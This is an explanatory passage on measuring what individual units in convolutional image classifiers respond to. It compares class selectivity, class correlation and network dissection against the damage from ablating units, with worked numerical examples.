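The class a unit is most selective for can also be unexpected. Gale and colleagues generated artificial images that strongly activate a unit and asked volunteers what they saw. For unit 183 of conv5, the volunteers saw dogs, and the photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor". Most volunteers recognised an object in the images for only a few conv5 units, and the object never matched the class given by the selectivity index.

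Gale and colleagues conclude that class selectivity and precision give misleadingly high estimates, and that convolutional image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The second depends on how good a detector has to be, which they call a matter of terminology. The butterfly unit is also better than its false-alarm figure suggests, because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. A unit that responded to every monarch and to 1% of the other photographs would still produce 7,203 false alarms and 1,241 hits, so 85% of its alarms would be false.

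Balanced accuracy gives a more favourable result. Gale's team reports a score of 0.82 for the butterfly unit at its best threshold, calculated as the share of monarchs above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus one. This corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, higher than the 85.6% that Bau and colleagues found for their aeroplane unit. The comparison favours the butterfly unit because Gale's team, unlike Bau's, chose the best threshold afterwards and used training images that the network had classified correctly. Still, the butterfly unit's activity gives a good deal of information about whether a photograph shows a monarch.

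### Useful without being a detector

A selective unit can be useful without being a detector, because the next layer combines evidence from many units. Suppose five units each respond to 90% of monarchs and 10% of other images, and their errors are independent. On the images that Gale's team used, each unit alone would give 1,117 hits and about 72,000 false alarms. A unit in the next layer that fires when at least four of the five are active would detect 92% of the monarchs, or 1,140, with only about 330 false alarms. Units in a real network share many of their errors, so combining them would still help, but by less.

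Gale and colleagues accept part of this argument. They suggest that the butterfly unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes, and they note that removing the most selective units tends to hurt performance on the corresponding classes more than on others. They still do not consider this enough to call the unit a detector. Their objection is to the label, and it leaves open whether the network relies on the unit.

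Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, offer some evidence that units can be informative whichever measure selects them. They studied a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects, and ranked its filters by four measures of selectivity for faces. One was an index that picks out filters responding at least about twice as strongly to faces as to other things, and the other three were statistical comparisons of the two sets of responses. The index ranked the filters differently from the other measures. Its ranking was also the closest to a ranking by how much damage removing each filter caused, though with an absolute correlation of only 0.29. Yet when they trained a simple classifier to distinguish 100 people using the activity of 96 filters chosen by each measure, all four sets did about equally well. They give no figure in the text for 96 filters picked at random,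 so it is hard to tell how much selectivity contributed to that success.

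## Class correlation

Class correlation compares a unit's activation with the probability that the network gives to a class. It therefore takes into account the network's output, which is also used to judge the effect of ablation. Class selectivity doesn't, because it depends only on the image labels and the unit's average activation for each label.

### The formula and a worked example

For unit u and class k, class correlation is the Pearson correlation, over a set of images, between the unit's activation a_u and the predicted probability p_k:

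r(u, k) = E[(a_u − ā_u)(p_k − p̄_k)] / (σ_a σ_p)

E is the average over the images, the bars mark means, and σ_a and σ_p are the standard deviations of the activation and the probability. The correlation is 1 if the two follow a rising straight line, −1 if they follow a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relation. A unit in a Places365 network has 365 such values, and Zhou and colleagues take the largest as its overall score.

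Take a unit and four images:

| Image | Label | Activation | Probability of "bedroom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bedroom | 4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | hotel room | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | waterfall | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | bedroom | 2 | 0.1 |

The means are 2 and 0.4. Multiplying each image's two deviations from these means gives 1.0, 0, 0.6 and 0, which average 0.4. The standard deviations are 1.41 and 0.33, so r = 0.4/(1.41 × 0.33), or about 0.85.

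Repeating the calculation on a real network requires two choices that Zhou and colleagues do not describe. They mention only the unit's activations and the probabilities "for the same set of input images". One choice is how to reduce the feature map, which has 169 values in AlexNet's conv5, to a single number per image. The obvious option is to average over positions, but the peak could also be used.

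A third possibility is to treat every position as a separate observation and repeat the image's probability 169 times. The numerator stays the same as with averages, but σ_a grows because it now includes the variation within each map. The correlation is multiplied by the square root of the share of the variance that lies between images, so it halves if that share is a quarter. This factor is the same for all of a unit's classes, so the unit keeps its top class. But correlations shrink more for units that respond to small objects than for units that respond to whole scenes, which can change how the units rank against each other.

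The other unstated choice is which images to use. A network is usually more confident and more often right on its training images, so its probabilities are closer to the labels on those images. Validation images are the natural choice for comparing class correlation with ablation, which also uses them.

### From pairs of units to units and classes

Zhou and colleagues credit the idea to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), which instead used correlation to test whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same units. Li and colleagues trained four networks of nearly the same design as AlexNet on ImageNet, all with accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%, and correlated the units of one network with the units in the same layer of another. In conv1, the best-matched pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst-matched about 0.3, so the networks shared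 only some of their units.

Li and colleagues treated every position in a convolutional map as a separate observation, which works when both sides of the comparison are feature maps of the same size. They chose correlation because it ignores the scale of the activations. When they checked it against mutual information, seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

Two highly correlated units respond to much the same things. Zhou and colleagues replace the second unit with a class probability and describe the result as the amount of information the unit carries. The check with mutual information doesn't support that reading, because it covered only pairs of units. The imaginary unit that fires on 183 of the 365 classes carries far more information than a perfect bedroom detector, but its correlation with any one class is only about 0.05.

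### The network's answer instead of the label

In the worked example, the network misclassifies image 4, which shows a bedroom. Replacing the network's probabilities with labels (1 for a bedroom, 0 for anything else) lowers the correlation from 0.85 to 0.71. The unit is only half as active on image 4 as on image 1, which matches the network's low bedroom probability for image 4 better than its label of 1.

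Such cases are common because the scene networks discussed here misclassify about half of their validation images. When a bed unit is active on a photograph labelled "bedroom" and the network predicts "hotel room", class selectivity counts the activation toward bedrooms, while class correlation counts it mostly toward hotel rooms. Class correlation is better for studying what the unit contributes to the network's predictions.

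Bau and colleagues separated the label from the network's answer by altering photographs so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network gives a chosen wrong answer. When they made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and the units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where the picture has no such objects. Across 1,000 altered images, the labels stayed the same but unit activity changed with the answer, and it changed most in the units whose removal most harms accuracy on the original class or the false one.

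One can also correlate activations with the true labels. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* does this for networks that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For each of four classes, it takes the largest absolute correlation over all filters in a layer, then averages the four. It also subtracts the same average for an untrained network. Scene networks could use this control too, since even random filters respond differently to a dark cave and a bright beach.

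The softmax gives the predicted probability drawbacks of its own. A unit that raises the scores of "bedroom" and "youth hostel" equally doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, so both may rise only slightly if the two classes already share most of the probability. The softmax also flattens differences in score when one class is already far ahead. With a single rival class, raising the bedroom score from 5 points ahead to 10 points ahead moves the probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995. Correlating the activation with the score z_k would avoid this flattening, but scores also contain shifts common to all classes, which don't affect the answer.

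### Units A, B and C again

Class selectivity uses only a unit's average activation for each class, whereas class correlation also depends on how much the activation varies among images of the same class. The three imaginary units from the discussion of selectivity show the difference. Suppose the network is always right and certain, so the predicted probability is 1 on images of the class and 0 on all other images.

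If a unit fires equally on every image of m classes out of K, its correlation with each of them is

r = √[(K − m) / (m(K − 1))]

which is close to 1/√m when K is large. If it fires on a share q of the images of one class and nowhere else, then

r = √[q(K − 1) / (K − q)]

which is close to √q.

| Unit | Class selectivity | Class correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A: all images of one class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
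| B: all images of ten classes | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| C: 5% of the images of one class | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| All images of 183 classes | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Both results follow from an approximation for units that are either on or off and seldom on. The correlation is roughly the square root of the product of two shares: the share of the class's images on which the unit fires, and the share of the unit's firings that fall on the class. These shares are 100% and 10% for unit B, and 5% and 100% for unit C.

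The monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues examined has a selectivity of 0.92, but its class correlation would also be low. If the unit counted as on only for the 60 images that activate it most, the correlation would be about 0.22. At the lower threshold that best separates monarchs from other images, many other images would also turn the unit on, so the correlation would not be much above 0.1. These figures treat the activation as on or off, and the correlation of the raw activation may differ.

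Nearly silent units also inflate class correlation less than class selectivity. A unit that fires on a single validation image has a correlation of about 0.10 and a selectivity of 1. A unit that fires at random on one image in a thousand, including two in its top class, has a correlation of about 0.03 and a selectivity of about 0.91. A dead unit still needs a separate rule, because its standard deviation is zero and the correlation formula gives 0/0.

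Adding a constant to every activation changes selectivity but not the correlation, and the correlation formula also works with negative activations. The number of classes affects the correlation less than it affects selectivity. For a unit that responds equally to five classes, increasing the total number of classes from 10 to 365 raises selectivity from 0.38 to 0.98, but raises the correlation only from 0.33 to 0.44.

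### Why it seems closer to importance

Setting a unit to zero can only change the network's prediction on images where the unit was active. Removing unit C can therefore lower accuracy on its class by at most 5 percentage points, and can't affect accuracy on any other class. The unit's low class correlation is a better indication of this limited effect than its perfect selectivity. Class correlation also takes into account the network's output, which is where the damage from ablation is measured, so one would expect it to predict that damage better than selectivity does.

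The argument doesn't apply to unit B. Removing unit B could reduce accuracy on each of ten classes from 100% to zero, compared with only one class for unit A, yet B's correlation is less than a third of A's. The measure gives broad units lower scores whether or not removing them would reduce accuracy.

### Following a prediction without causing it

A unit's activity can follow a prediction that other units produce. Consider a small network that decides between "bedroom" and "other". Three units each output 1 on every bedroom and 0 on everything else. The network computes

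z = 4u₁ + 4u₂ + 0u₃ − 2

and turns z into the probability of "bedroom" with 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is the softmax for two classes when the other score is zero. Units 1 and 2 are duplicates. Unit 3 responds in the same way, but its outgoing weight is zero, so the network never uses it.

| Units removed | Probability of "bedroom" on bedrooms | Accuracy on bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 100% |
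| 1 | 0.88 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 100% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.12 | 0% |

All three units have a class correlation and a class selectivity of 1, but removing any one of them does not reduce accuracy. That result is misleading for units 1 and 2, because the network needs at least one of them, while unit 3 really does contribute nothing. So a unit with a high class correlation can be either redundant or irrelevant if removing it does no damage. To find out which, one has to look at the outgoing weights or remove several units at once.

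Exact duplicates and weights of exactly zero are unlikely in a trained AlexNet, but near-duplicates are plausible. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters to represent faces where another uses five. They also computed correlations between units of the same network, which would help to identify such groups. A weight close to zero has nearly the same effect as zero, and class correlation can't detect it because a unit's activations don't depend on its outgoing weights.

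A unit's activation and a class's probability often correlate because both depend on something in the photograph. Bedrooms tend to have carpets, so a carpet unit will correlate with the probability of "bedroom" even in a network that recognises bedrooms by their beds. Bau and colleagues found a related problem in a network that generates pictures of kitchens. A threshold on one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the network also generated large windows while that unit was inactive. They call such correlations suggestive but not proof of a cause. Bau (2021) makes the same point in his doctoral thesis, and tests for causes by forcing sets of units on and off and measuring how much of the object appears or disappears.

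One way to improve class correlation is to use a unit's contribution to the output instead of its activation. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) tests a version of this in ViT-B, an image transformer. It breaks down both activations and estimated contributions into recurring patterns, finds the pattern that correlates best with a target class, and removes it. It compares the harm to that class with the harm to a random other class, using ten images of each. Removing contribution patterns caused harm that was more specific to the target class than removing activation patterns did. In the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image, removing activation patterns had almost no class-specific effect.

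In the small network above, this approach would detect unit 3, whose contribution is always zero, but the duplicates would still score 1. A unit with an outgoing weight of 0.04 would also score 1, because correlation ignores scale. Li and colleagues wanted that property for matching units between networks, but using correlation to judge importance loses the size of the effect.

A unit's correlations can also change when the rest of the network changes. *How Do You Act?* (2020) correlates unit activations with the actions chosen by a network that controls an agent, before and after removing blocks of 20 units. The correlations generally rose after the two removals that made the agent fail its task. Weaker and less distinct correlations tended to go with better performance. An agent's actions determine what it encounters next, so part of the rise may come from different inputs, which would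 not happen with a fixed set of photographs.

### Negative correlations

A unit may also matter because it lowers a class's score. Suppose a unit fires on every image from 182 classes, never on bedrooms, and lowers the bedroom score whenever it fires. Removing it could make the network misclassify many other rooms as bedrooms. But its correlation with "bedroom" is only −0.05, because it is also silent on 182 other classes, so its silence is weak evidence that an image shows a bedroom. The correlation would reach −1 only if the unit fired equally on all images except those of bedrooms.

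Taking the largest of a unit's 365 correlations discards these values, and taking the largest absolute value would seldom select one as weak as −0.05. The damage from ablation also tends to appear in other classes. Accuracy on bedrooms may even rise, while accuracy falls on the classes that the network now mistakes for bedrooms.

Bau and colleagues found that the units whose removal most reduced their VGG-16 network's balanced accuracy on a class were mostly positively correlated with that class, so negative evidence of this kind was the exception among them. Different classes relied on different combinations of units. This suggests that the network recognises a scene mainly by what is present. Balanced accuracy probably favours this result, though, because it depends mostly on how many photographs of the class the network misses, while a unit that counts against a class mostly prevents false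 alarms.

The finding that important units correlate positively with a class doesn't imply that positively correlated units are important. If the 20 most important of 512 units all correlated positively with a class, and so did half of the other 492, only 20 of the 266 positively correlated units would be among the most important. A positive correlation also need not be large. The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which appear in many other scenes, so their correlations with "ski resort" may well be modest, like those of unit B.

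## Concept alignment and network dissection

Class selectivity and class correlation describe a unit only in terms of the network's own classes, so they can link a unit to bedrooms but not to beds. Concept alignment compares the region of an image where a unit is strongly active with regions labelled "bed", "lamp" or "brown", and names the unit after the label that matches best. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, which is called network dissection. It takes one run of the network over a collection of labelled images and no further training.

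The team built that collection, Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), from five existing datasets. It has about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories, and the number of images per label varies widely.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
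| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The middle column adds up to 1,376, probably because some words belong to more than one category. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A program labels every pixel with one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

### From activations to a label

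For a unit u, the method has six steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the threshold T_u that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T_u. In image x, these pixels form the unit's mask, M_u(x).
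5. For each concept c, compare the masks with the labelled regions L_c(x) over the whole collection, using the formula below.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest score, and call the unit a detector for it if the score exceeds 0.04.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(u, c) = Σ_x |M_u(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_u(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both regions, and the denominator counts those that lie in at least one. The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as c. Otherwise an image from the texture collection, where nobody outlined any objects, would count as an image without objects.

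In AlexNet's conv5, 60,000 images give about 10.1 million positions, and 0.5% of these is 50,700, enough to fill 300 complete feature maps. Each unit's threshold comes from its own activations, so doubling the unit's output or adding a constant to it doesn't change its mask. The rule fails for units that are active at fewer than 0.5% of positions, because no threshold selects the required number.

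This small example uses three images of 100 pixels each. The mask covers 5% of the pixels instead of 0.5% to keep the numbers readable.

| Image | Mask | Bed | Mask on bed | Pillow | Mask on pillow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 30 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 50 | 11 | 10 | 8 |

For "bed", the union is 15 + 50 − 11 = 54 pixels and the IoU is 11/54 = 0.20. For "pillow", the IoU is 8/(15 + 10 − 8) = 0.47. The unit therefore gets the label "pillow", although more of its mask lies on beds than on pillows. The IoU for "bed" is lower because the beds cover more than three times as many pixels as the mask.

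### How the size of a concept limits its score

The same thing happens in real networks, because the threshold gives every mask about the same total size. The IoU of a mask and a concept can't exceed the smaller one's share of all pixels divided by the larger one's. A mask covering 0.5% of pixels therefore can't score above 0.05 against a concept covering 10%, even if it lies entirely inside the concept.

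| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest IoU, mask of 0.5% | Highest IoU, mask of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With a 0.5% mask, only concepts that cover between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels can reach the cut-off of 0.04. These limits are approximate because a mask may cover more than 0.5% of the images in which a category has labels. The eleven colour names together cover all the pixels, so the average colour covers 9% and can score at most about 0.055.

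The same IoU can therefore describe very different units. Suppose two units both have an IoU of 0.04, one for a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels and the other for a concept that covers 10%. The first unit has only 8% of its mask on its concept, and the second has 81%. Although 8% is about 15 times what would be expected from a randomly placed mask, few people would call the first unit a detector.

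In their longer account of the method, Zhou and colleagues say they chose a strict threshold to bring out the specific concepts a unit responds to. They varied the share of activations above the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. The method missed some objects when the share was below 0.5%, and labelled more units as colours or textures when it was well above that. At the looser settings, it gave the label "brown" to both a unit that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses. The authors conclude that both units are generally sensitive to brown. That may be true, but a larger mask also fits large regions better, so part of the shift towards colours would occur anyway.

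### The 2020 version and the aeroplane unit

In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced the human outlines with labels from a segmentation model, a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Researchers can therefore dissect a network using photographs that nobody has annotated. The team also raised the share of activations above the threshold to 1% and scored each unit against 1,825 concepts. Around 1,340 of these are artificial parts: the top, bottom, left and right halves of 335 kinds of object.

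In conv5_3 of the VGG-16 trained on Places365, the 512 units matched 93 distinct concepts with an IoU of at least 4%: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several concepts, such as "head", matched more than one unit. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, the units matched fewer object classes (28) and slightly more parts (25).

The segmentation model has a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials, so even a unit that outlined every object perfectly would score far below 1 on many objects.

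A unit can classify photographs well despite a low IoU. The aeroplane unit has an IoU of only 9.0% for aeroplanes in scene photographs, but its balanced accuracy on ImageNet is 85.6%. IoU is computed over pixels, so a unit that responded only to the tail fin of every aeroplane would miss most of each aeroplane's area. It could still detect an aeroplane in every photograph, because the ImageNet test requires only one activation above 23.4 anywhere in the photograph.

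Rarity also lowers the score, because the rule marks 1% of positions however rare the concept is. If aeroplanes took up a tenth of every photograph in the five aviation classes and appeared nowhere else, they would cover 0.14% of all pixels, and the highest possible IoU for a 1% mask would be 0.14. A score of 0.09 would mean that the mask covered two thirds of the aeroplane area and that 91% of the mask lay on other things.

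### What human raters made of the labels

The 2017 team had people evaluate its labels for units in an AlexNet trained on Places205. Paid raters saw 15 images for each unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and decided whether a word or phrase described most of them. Some of the phrases came from network dissection and the others from people who had described the same units for the 2014 study of object detectors. In conv5, raters judged 71% of the dissection labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human ones. In conv1 the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns in early layers.

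These percentages cover only the units for which raters had already accepted a human description, 194 of the 256 in conv5. If every label for the other 62 units were wrong, the method would have described 54% of the layer. The selection also favours the human labels, because they had already passed a first vote.

In conv5, raters accepted 75% of the labels from dissection for objects, 86% for scenes and 39% for textures. They accepted 96% of the human phrases for textures and 81% for scenes, where the gap between the two methods was one unit. Some of the disagreements between people and dissection look like two descriptions of one pattern. For example, the human phrase for one conv4 unit was "horizontal lines", and the label from dissection was "crosswalk".

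Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that raters in this check can't notice when a label is too general, because they see only the images that activate a unit most. If all 15 images show dogs, "animal" describes them correctly, even if the unit ignores cats and horses.

### Objections and replies

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) finds the evidence for concept units weak. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, he objects that the IoU cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low and that its authors never justify it. He adds that the best examples they show reach an IoU of only about 30%, and that units match only about a quarter of Broden's concepts even in ResNet, the network with the most matches.

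An IoU of 30% is a closer match than it sounds, because it means that 46% of each region lies inside the other when the two are equal in size. The cut-off of 0.04 is harder to defend. Bau and colleagues report that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks the same. That is enough for comparing networks, their main purpose, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular unit detects lamps, because 0.04 is close to the maximum for a large concept and a weak match for a small one. A cut-off set as a fraction of each concept's maximum IoU would be fairer. The current threshold does still distinguish between sets of units, since random mixtures of the same units match far fewer concepts.

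The vocabulary is also a problem, because a unit can score only for concepts that someone has labelled. Zhou's group gives "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that Broden lacks. A unit for the legs of wooden stools would have a low IoU for "chair", and a concept that several units represent jointly may match none of them. Some units respond to combinations that no single word describes, such as a GoogLeNet unit active on both white ellipsoids and jets. A low score can therefore mean either that the unit responds to nothing nameable or that the right name is missing from the vocabulary, and researchers who compare alignment with damage from ablation can't tell which.

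Network dissection also ignores a unit's activations below its threshold, although the next layer receives them too. For example, Gale and colleagues ran bus units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. The two best bus units in a VGG-16 trained on Places365, each with an IoU of 0.15, were active on 99% of the bus photographs, but also on 64% and 49% of the others.

Within the VGG-16, IoU still ranked the units well. Across its seven bus units, the IoU fell from 0.15 to 0.04, and the share of buses among the 100 photographs that activated a unit most fell from about half to 8%, in nearly the same order. (A random choice of photographs would contain 0.3% buses.)

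In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, ranking the bus units by IoU no longer predicted which had the most buses among their top 100 images. The unit with the highest IoU, 0.11, had none, while one with an IoU of 0.08 had 58. Part of the reason may be that Broden and ImageNet contain different pictures. A unit for large painted vehicles would match the buses in Broden's street scenes well but respond more strongly to ImageNet's ambulances, so the label "bus" would fit it better on Broden than on ImageNet.

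Freiesleben's most basic objection is that a label leaves out what the unit does. He proposes that a unit represents a concept only if it meets two conditions: it is active when the concept is present, and removing it takes away the concept's role in the network's predictions. Network dissection tests only the first condition. The two groups that developed it would probably accept this, since the 2017 paper treats interpretability and classification performance as separate properties, and both groups later removed units.

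### Longer labels

One remedy for the limited vocabulary is to use compositional labels, which join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended network dissection in this way. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, describe the search for these labels. It starts with the single concepts that have the highest IoU, combines each of them with every concept in the vocabulary, keeps the best results and repeats until the labels reach a set length.

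In one of their examples, a unit's label grows into a list of sports grounds that includes bullrings, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields and railings, and its IoU rises from 0.049 to 0.169. The longer label expresses something that no single Broden word captures. But each kind of ground covers few pixels, so joining several also brings the labelled area closer to the size of the mask, which raises the maximum possible IoU.

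The search can never lower the IoU, because the shorter labels remain candidates. In four networks trained on Places365, three-concept labels had a higher IoU than single-concept labels for at least 99.8% of units. With about a thousand concepts to choose from, adding one of them nearly always improves the fit a little, so a higher IoU is poor evidence that the longer label is a better description.

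Makinwa and colleagues therefore propose another score, detection accuracy:

D(u, c) = (images where the unit's mask touches concept c) / (images that contain c)

By this score, single concepts were the better label for 56% of the units in ResNet-18 and 38% of those in AlexNet. Detection accuracy was also more closely related than IoU to the network's performance. For each unit in ResNet-18, the researchers measured the network's classification accuracy on images in which the unit was active and its labelled concept was present. Across units with single-concept labels, classification accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with detection accuracy and 0.04 with IoU. This suggests that units which detect their concept consistently tend to be active on scenes that the network recognises well, but it doesn't show that those units are responsible for the recognition.

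Detection accuracy has its own bias, toward shorter labels. If two concepts occur in different images, the score for "A or B" lies between the scores for A and B, so the longer label can't score higher than the better of the two. The measure also doesn't count false alarms, so a unit whose mask touched something in every image would score well for almost any large object. When the researchers used it to choose among the candidate labels, 438 of ResNet-18's 512 units ended up with a single concept, and the correlations with the network's accuracy fell. It worked better for deciding when to stop adding words to a label chosen by IoU. With that rule, 245 units kept a single concept.

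### Labels from vision-language models

Newer methods do not need labelled regions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to find the word, from any chosen list, whose scores best follow the unit's activity over a set of images. Because the comparison uses whole images, it ignores where in the picture the unit responds. A unit that detects snow and a unit that detects skis could easily get the same label if snow and skis usually appear together.

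*LINE* (2026) also removes the fixed list. A language model proposes labels over several rounds, with the help of a text-to-image model. Its labels are often more specific than those of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, another labelling method. For example, it gives "hen" where the others give "chicken". LINE can miss a concept that the image generator fails to draw, which happens with abstract ones.

The same paper tests some labels by using an image generator to remove the labelled object from a photograph while leaving the rest of the scene in place. Removing a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another reduced the activations of the corresponding units in a ResNet-50 almost to zero. This is stronger evidence than overlap, because it separates the train from the rails and smoke-filled stations that tend to appear with it. However, these are selected examples, and the experiment shows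 what activates a unit, not what the unit contributes to the network's answer.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues asked which of the many scores in use can be used to identify a correct label. They begin with images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical unit is active on the first three, so its correct label is "pet".

| Label | Share of the unit's active images that show it | Share of its images on which the unit is active | IoU |
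|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score rates "animal", which is too general, as highly as "pet", and the second does the same for "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. Only IoU rates the correct label, "pet", above all the others. The 2017 human check resembles the first score, and detection accuracy resembles the second.

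The team turned this into two tests. The missing labels test deletes half of a correct concept's labels at random, and the extra labels test makes the concept too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scores, five passed: IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. One score that failed was the difference between a unit's mean activation with and without the concept. The authors regard passing as a minimum requirement and don't claim it makes a score reliable.

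Class selectivity was not among the 18, but it is a rescaled difference of means and has the same weakness. If a unit is active on all 100 images of one class out of 365 and on no others, its selectivity and its correlation with the class label are both 1. If half of those images then lose their class label and count as "other", selectivity falls only to 0.997, while the correlation falls to 0.71. This is another reason to prefer class correlation to selectivity for describing what a unit responds to.

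In network dissection, the fixed size of the mask makes IoU insensitive to missing labels for large concepts and to added wrong labels for small ones, so its pass is less reassuring than it looks. If a mask covering 0.5% of the pixels lies entirely inside a concept covering 10%, deleting half of the concept's labels at random lowers the IoU only from 0.050 to 0.048. For a concept that matches the mask exactly, the same deletion lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5. If the mask contains all of a concept covering 0.05% of the pixels, adding an equal number of wrong labels outside the mask lowers the IoU only from 0.10 to 0.09.

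A label can also depend on which images are in the collection. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives bounds on how far a score such as IoU, measured on a sample of images, can differ from its true value. It also uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing images and repeats the labelling on each, to produce a set of concepts with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. For a Broden scene label based on 38 images, such a set might well contain several concepts, where network dissection reports one.

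## How well the three measures predict the damage from removing one unit

A unit can respond strongly to beds even if the network would recognise bedrooms just as well without it. Class selectivity, class correlation and concept alignment provide little or no information about the rest of the network, so using them as a substitute for ablation requires an assumption about how much the rest of the network relies on the unit.

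### From activity to damage

For a class k, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The unit is more active on images of class k than on other images.
2. Later layers treat its activity as evidence for class k.
3. No other unit supplies the same evidence.
4. Therefore, removing the unit makes the network misclassify images of class k.

Class selectivity supports only the claim about activity, and only imperfectly, since a unit that is inactive on 95% of its class's images can still score 1. Class correlation supports that claim better. It is also weak evidence that later layers use the unit. A unit that raises a class's probability will usually correlate with that class, but a unit with no outgoing connections can correlate just as well.

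Concept alignment predicts the damage less directly because it links a unit to a concept rather than a class. It can show that a unit is active on beds, but predicting which classes its removal will damage also requires knowing that beds are evidence for bedrooms and youth hostels. That link is hardly in doubt, but it is much less clear which classes would be damaged by removing a unit labelled "brown".

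None of the three measures shows whether other units supply the same evidence. Each score describes one unit, so the score of a unit that detects beds is the same whether the layer contains no other bed units or ten. Duplicates are a real possibility, since the scene network of 2014 had 15 units for buildings in one layer.

The argument also leaves out how much a unit contributes to the class score. Suppose the score for "bedroom" is 3 points ahead of the next class on some photograph. Removing a unit that contributes 2 points leaves the answer right, and removing one that contributes 4 makes it wrong. None of the three measures depends on the scale of a unit's output, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

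We should therefore expect the damage from removing a high-scoring unit to vary widely from unit to unit. Experiments are needed to measure how well the scores still predict that damage.

### Selectivity and damage over all classes

Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's class selectivity with the damage from removing it in three networks. The first had two fully connected hidden layers and was trained on MNIST handwritten digits. The others were an eleven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

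Damage here means the rise in the network's loss on test images. A classifier's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right class, averaged over images. If removing a unit lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that image rises from 0.11 to 0.51. The network may still classify the image correctly, so loss can rise even when accuracy stays the same.

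In the digit network, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did almost no harm. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

The figure of −0.428 covers units from all layers together. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer, they found that early layers accounted for most of the negative relation and that later layers showed none. Two of their other findings show how combining layers can produce a negative correlation. Selectivity rises with depth, and removing a unit from an early layer does more harm. Consider two imaginary layers of four units each:

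| Layer | Selectivity of each unit | Damage from removing each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 6, 8, 5, 7 |
| Late | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |

The correlation between selectivity and damage is exactly zero within each layer, but −0.76 across all eight units. Some of the negative relation in the CIFAR-10 network may also exist within its early layers, but the correlation of −0.428 doesn't show that a selective unit matters less than other units in its layer. In the layers where object detectors appear, selectivity and damage were unrelated.

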